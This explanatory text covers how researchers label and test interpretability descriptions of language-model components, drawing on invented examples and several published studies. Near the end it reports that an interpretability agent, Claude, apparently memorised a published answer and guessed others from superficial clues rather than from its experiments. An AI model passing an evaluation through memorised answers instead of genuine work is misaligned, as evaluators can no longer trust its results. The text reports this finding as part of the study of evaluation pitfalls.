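After choosing a component and measuring it on new documents, a researcher has to turn the three records into a sentence that someone else can check. One workable form is "fires when X, on tokens Y, and raises the probability of Z". X comes from the firing contexts, Y from the firing tokens and Z from the deletions. Any one of these claims can be wrong while the other two are right.

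### When the records agree

This example uses an invented component. It fires at 2,000 of a million positions, 1,940 of them on the names of months. It fires on 147 of the 150 occurrences of "October", but on only 180 of the 300 occurrences of "May" with a capital letter. In the other 120, "May" is a surname or a verb, as in "May I come in".

At 1,100 of the month firings, the next token is a day of the month. Deleting the component raises the loss on those tokens by 0.85 nats on average, which divides the probability of the right day by about 2.3. At another 400, the next token is a year, and the loss rises by 0.30 nats. At the remaining 440, the loss rises by 0.01 nats.

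The interpretation is that the component fires on the name of a month in a date and raises the probability of a day number and, less strongly, of a year. Any one record alone would have suggested something slightly different. A reader with only the passages might write "dates" and expect the component to fire on days and years too. The token list suggests "months", but the component doesn't fire on "May" when it is a person's name. The deletions suggest "numbers", but the component doesn't help predict numbers outside dates.

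The written interpretation should also include the rates. If readers know that 3 percent of the component's recorded firings were not on months, they won't treat a single later firing on "Easter" as evidence against the interpretation.

### When contexts suggest a topic and deletions a point of grammar

A second invented component fires at 12,000 of a million positions, nearly all of them in obituaries and short lives of historical figures. It stays active for whole paragraphs, so the tokens it fires on most are "the", "of" and the comma. The passages suggest the label "obituaries", and a reader might expect the component to help predict words such as "funeral". These are the deletion effects, grouped by next token:

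| Next token | Positions | Mean deletion effect (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| was | 260 | 0.45 |
| had | 90 | 0.38 |
| is | 15 | −0.60 |
| died | 40 | 0.01 |
| funeral | 12 | 0.00 |
| all others | 11,583 | 0.00 |

Deleting the component does nearly all its damage to predictions of "was" and "had" and improves predictions of "is", so the component favours the past tense. The average effect over all firings is only 0.012 nats, so the component would look unimportant if the researcher didn't group the effects.

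"Obituaries" is still a fair description of where the component fires, but it would be a mistake to guess from the topic which predictions the component helps. The zero effect of deletion on "funeral" doesn't rule out that the component helps predict that word, because later components may compensate for the loss.

The component may mark the subject of the text as dead, which would explain both where it fires and what deleting it changes. To test this hypothesis, the researcher can compare "The chemist, who died in 1934," with "The chemist, who retired in 1934,". If the component fires only after the first phrase, that supports the hypothesis. If it fires after both, it probably responds to biography in general.

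### Descriptions from inputs and from outputs

Most published labels describe a component's inputs, the passages and tokens that make it fire. A label can also describe its outputs, the tokens it makes more or less likely. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues tried explaining neurons by the next token. Liu and Deng report in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) that this generally did worse than the baseline, probably because neurons respond to several unrelated things.

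Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues combined both kinds of evidence for latents in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). According to Liu and Deng, the team multiplied each latent's writing direction by the model's final matrix, as the logit lens does, and used the resulting tokens to enrich labels that a language model wrote. The team dropped the equivalent calculation for inputs because it scored worse in their pipeline.

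Liu and Deng restore that calculation and do without passages altogether. For each latent and each vocabulary entry they compute two scores from the weights:

input score = reading direction · the token's embedding

output score = writing direction · the token's column in the final matrix

Before the second product, Liu and Deng apply the model's final normalization to the writing direction. One latent in Gemma-2-9B has "freezer", "refrigeration" and "frozen" among its ten highest output scores. They call a latent semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and embeddings, and if a few tokens dominate the scores. By output score, an average of 24 to 26 percent of latents per layer are semantic in two Gemma 2 models, and 21 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. The percentages depend on their cutoffs, but most latents have no clear list of promoted tokens that could serve as Z.

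The two scores are also useful at different depths. In Llama, almost no latents in early layers have coherent output tokens, but over half of those in the last layer do. Coherent input tokens are common in the first layers and very rare after the first third of the model. An early latent may therefore be easy to describe by the tokens it detects, and a late one by the tokens it predicts.

To check the output scores, Liu and Deng deleted up to 100 semantic latents in each of 16 layers. They deleted each latent at the position where it fires most strongly in a collection of text and measured the absolute change in the logit of its top output token. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across layers, compared with 0.02 to 0.12 for matched controls. A change of 0.8 multiplies or divides the token's odds by 2.2, and a change of 7.1 by about 1,200.

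This is good evidence that later layers usually don't cancel what the latent writes, but three features of the test make the contrast look larger. The measured token is tied to the chosen latent's writing direction and not to the control's, as in Cho and colleagues' deletions of single-word latents. The control's writing direction has nearly the same length, but its activation isn't matched, and it only happens to fire at a position where the semantic latent peaks. The top token may also be implausible in the text, and a token with a probability of one in a billion stays negligible even if its odds rise 1,200 times.

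The median KL divergence was 0.02 to 0.38 nats for the semantic latents and at most 0.005 nats for the controls. The semantic latents therefore affect predictions, although in most layers the typical effect at their strongest firing is below 0.25 nats.

Some latents mainly affect where the next layer attends. Liu and Deng also identified these from the weights, by multiplying the latents' writing directions by the next layer's query and key matrices. Deleting latents that act through queries changed the targeted attention more than deleting matched controls did, with median ratios of 43 to 2,161 across tests. For latents that act through keys, the median ratios were 9 to 37. An accurate interpretation of such a latent may have to end with "and makes later positions attend here" instead of naming tokens.

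### Labels written by a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, to label the 10,000 subcomponents that fire most often in their small model. For each one, the prompt contained:

- its layer, the kind of weight matrix it belongs to and its firing frequency
- up to 30 randomly chosen windows of 41 tokens in which its causal importance exceeds 0.1, with importance and activation marked at the firing positions
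- tables of the tokens most associated with its firing
- tables of the next tokens that the model predicts where it fires

Gemini's instructions are to rely mainly on causal importance and to treat positions with high activation but low importance as background. They also explain that the sign of an activation is arbitrary, because reversing both the reading and the writing direction leaves the subcomponent unchanged. Opposite signs within one subcomponent can still mark two different roles. Gemini returns an eight-word label and a short summary of its reasoning.

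This procedure covers the firing contexts and firing tokens well. Randomly chosen windows avoid the bias of top examples, and the importance scores, which training derives from deletions, help exclude firings that have no effect. But the prompt doesn't include the effects of deleting the subcomponent. The tables of next tokens come from the intact model, so they show what the model predicts where the subcomponent fires, whether or not the subcomponent caused the prediction. For example, the invented business-news component from the section on deletion fires after numbers and suppresses "percent". Since "percent" often follows a number, it could still rank high in such a table, and a labeller might conclude that the component promotes it.

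Adding deletions would take little compute for a model this small. Rerunning 30 passages of 512 tokens, the model's full length, for each of 10,000 subcomponents means processing about 154 million tokens, compared with about 52 billion in training.

The word limit also restricts what a label can include. "Month names in dates, predicting a day number" fits in eight words, but describing both the topic and the effect of the obituary component would take more, so the labeller would have to choose one.

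### Scoring a label

The oldest common test comes from the same 2023 work by Bills and colleagues. A language model, called the simulator, takes the label and a new passage and predicts the component's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

For example, the month component might have activations of 0, 0, 0, 8 and 0 on the five tokens of "It opened on October 3". A simulator given the label "months in dates" might predict 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0, which gives a correlation of 1 because correlation doesn't depend on scale. If the label were "dates", the simulator might also predict 10 on "3", which would lower the correlation to 0.61.

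In a test that takes less work, a judge sorts passages into those where the component fires and those where it doesn't. Both labels would pass this test on the October sentence, since the component fires somewhere in it. If the researcher highlights particular tokens and asks the judge whether the component fires on them, the test can distinguish the labels again.

Neither method would reveal a problem with the label "obituaries" for the component that favours the past tense. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposed scoring labels by intervention as well. The researcher changes the component's activity and tests whether the label helps a judge predict how the model's output changes. A judge given "obituaries" would probably predict, wrongly, that deleting the component leads to fewer words about funerals.

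| Test | Firing contexts | Firing tokens | Deletion effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating activations | Checks | Checks | Ignores |
| Sorting whole passages | Checks | Mostly ignores | Ignores |
| Sorting highlighted tokens | Checks | Checks | Ignores |
| Predicting an intervention's effect | Mostly ignores | Mostly ignores | Checks, if the intervention is a deletion |

Amplifying a component is not equivalent to deleting it, because a component at ten times its usual strength may have effects that it never has on ordinary text. Cao and colleagues' meaning-matching test comes closer to connecting the records, though it uses an effect on another latent rather than on the next token.

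A single score also doesn't show which part of a label failed, so it makes sense to test each clause separately. For the last clause, a judge could read the label, a new passage and two tokens, and say which token would lose more probability if the component were deleted. Guessing would be right half the time. All these tests assume that there is something to label. The intruder test can check this first, since it doesn't need a label. And because latents from random transformers can also get good labels, a high score for the first two clauses doesn't show that training produced the component.

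### The same meaning in another form

New test passages usually come from the same kind of text as the passages used to write the label. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tests labels on the same content in different languages, scripts and wordings. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and converting between them changes only the script.

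The study uses 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, with paraphrases that native speakers checked. It takes latents of Gemma-3-27B that fire on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose published labels describe content. It then measures how often they fail to fire on other versions of the sentence:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian translation | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
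|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

One latent labelled "Olympic athletes" fires on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Karne suggests that latents respond most reliably to the forms the model saw most often in training. This fits the order of the columns, although the study estimates how common each form is from web statistics rather than from Gemma's training data.

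The gap between Serbian and the other languages is probably smaller than it looks in the table. Karne selected the latents because they fire on English and Russian versions of the same sentences, which gives those languages an advantage. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, and it shows a clear difference in the later layers.

A larger limitation is that the study records only which latents are active at the last token of each sentence. The "Olympic athletes" latent might fire on the Serbian word for "skier" earlier in the sentence and still count as a miss. Karne got much the same results without requiring labels about content, so the misses reflect the latents' behaviour more than a fault specific to content labels. A person who reads the label "Olympic athletes" would still be wrong to assume that the latent fires whenever the text mentions them. Because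 the study measures only firing, it does not show whether a latent's absence changes the prediction or whether a more general latent has the same effect.

### Models trained to explain components

Labelling from passages requires a new search of the corpus for every component. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, train a language model to label a component from its direction alone. They replace a token's embedding in the model's input with the direction and ask the model what kind of text activates the component. They use published labels for latents of Llama-3.1-8B as the training answers.

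They then tested the trained models, called explainers, on 1,550 latents that they had left out of training. A judge rated how similar each new label was to the published one, and a simulator measured how well it predicted activations. Both scores are out of 100:

| Source of the label | Similarity to published label | Simulator score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, explaining itself | 76.2 | 45.1 |
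| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 |
| Label of the most similar training latent | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Published label | 100 | 43.3 |

The explainers clearly do more than copy the label of a similar latent. Li and colleagues argue that models have privileged access to their own computations and so explain themselves better than other models can. The results for latents support a weaker claim, that similar internal representations seem to help. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model in the same family, did as well as Llama-3.1-8B explaining itself. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 74.1 after separate training had aligned its activations with the smaller model's, and 63.9 without that training. The advantage was larger on whole activations, which the explainers had not seen in training. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 on these, Llama-3-8B 49.3, the aligned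 70-billion-parameter model 33.8 and Qwen 21.1.

The explainer scores slightly higher on the simulator than the published labels it learned from, perhaps because training smooths out errors in individual labels. But the simulator also learned from published labels, so it may give higher scores to wording typical of them.

Those labels describe only when a latent fires, so an explainer trained on them can't be expected to describe what deleting the latent does. Li and colleagues also train models to predict how replacing an activation with one from another prompt changes the output. This is closer to a deletion record, but the replacement covers everything at a token position across a block of layers rather than a single component.

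### Agents that run their own experiments

A language model can also choose the experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.1 a set of prompts for one task and a component known to take part in it. Claude could look at attention patterns, apply the logit lens, write new prompts, and replace the component's output with the output it produced on another prompt. Claude used these tools about 14 times per component before writing its interpretation. A second language model then compared the interpretation with those in six published circuit analyses.

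The agent often agreed with the published interpretations, but a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered once did about as well. Agreement with published work can't show whether the agent's extra experiments improved its reasoning. Haklay and colleagues also found signs that Claude had memorised the published answer to at least one task and could guess others from superficial clues.

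The published answers can be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. The old label might still describe the head's behaviour on the original task, but on its own it would lead a reader to expect far more regular behaviour elsewhere.

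An open-ended interpretation usually has no published answer to compare with, so researchers must evaluate it by testing its predictions about new text and new interventions. Haklay and colleagues propose another test, based on whether components with the same described function can replace each other in the model.

### Editing a component

Editing is the most demanding test, because the researcher has to predict both what will change and what will stay the same. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make their small model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". They had found six subcomponents in one weight matrix that fire on the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all elsewhere, even when the same character appears outside one. They needed this selectivity because most colons have nothing to do with emoticons, so they couldn't change what follows every colon.

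They chose one of the six subcomponents and replaced its writing direction with one that strongly raises the logit of "o". They measured unwanted changes with two KL divergences from the original model. The first covers the 20 tokens on either side of a place where the subcomponent is causally important. The second covers text from the whole dataset, except positions where the subcomponent is causally important. An edit that disturbed some unrelated kind of text could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

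For comparison, the researchers trained low-rank adapters (LoRAs), which are small matrices added to the model's weights, to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon while changing predictions for the surrounding tokens as little as possible. With 10 training examples, an adapter had fewer side effects than the manual edit near emoticons but more across the dataset. With 947 examples, it had fewer in both places. The adapters benefited from the decomposition, though, because the researchers used the subcomponent's firings to find the training examples.

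The edit supports the first two clauses of the interpretation. If the subcomponent had fired widely outside emoticons, the edited model would have started predicting "o" in the wrong places. But the edit provides almost no evidence about the third clause, because it discards the original writing direction and so could have worked even if deleting the original subcomponent had no effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with them, and they describe the example as cherry-picked.

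An exploratory experiment on the same decomposition kept the writing direction and changed only its strength. The aim was to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. The first attempt rescaled 16 subcomponents related to German and often ruined French, Spanish and Italian too. Thirteen of the 16 labels described foreign text in general, and only one mentioned German alone. The experimenter then trained only the multiplier on the subcomponent with that label.

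This raised the loss on German to about 10.8 nats, the same as giving all 50,277 tokens equal probability, while adding less than 0.1 nats to the loss on English. Four tokens of German training text were enough, compared with 32 for adapters with at least about 55,000 trainable numbers. The single number had an advantage in this comparison, because researchers had already used a lot of text, including German, to find and label the subcomponent.

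The side effects are better evidence for the label. The edit barely harmed French and Spanish, even though the training objective protected only English. Adapters, including one confined to the same weight matrix, damaged both languages heavily, so the choice of matrix can't explain the difference. The edit did harm Italian, and the subcomponent's passages suggested that the label was too narrow because the subcomponent doesn't respond only to German.

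The most effective multiplier was negative, so it reversed the subcomponent's contribution instead of removing it. The result shows that the model's German predictions are very sensitive to this direction, but deleting the subcomponent might damage them much less. Before writing "raises the probability of German words", a researcher would still need to set the multiplier to zero and measure which words become less likely.

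If an edit like this had not affected German, the label could still have been right. Other components might have compensated, or the subcomponent might have fired on German without helping the model predict it. Damage to an unexpected kind of text is easier to interpret, because the researcher then knows which passages to read next.
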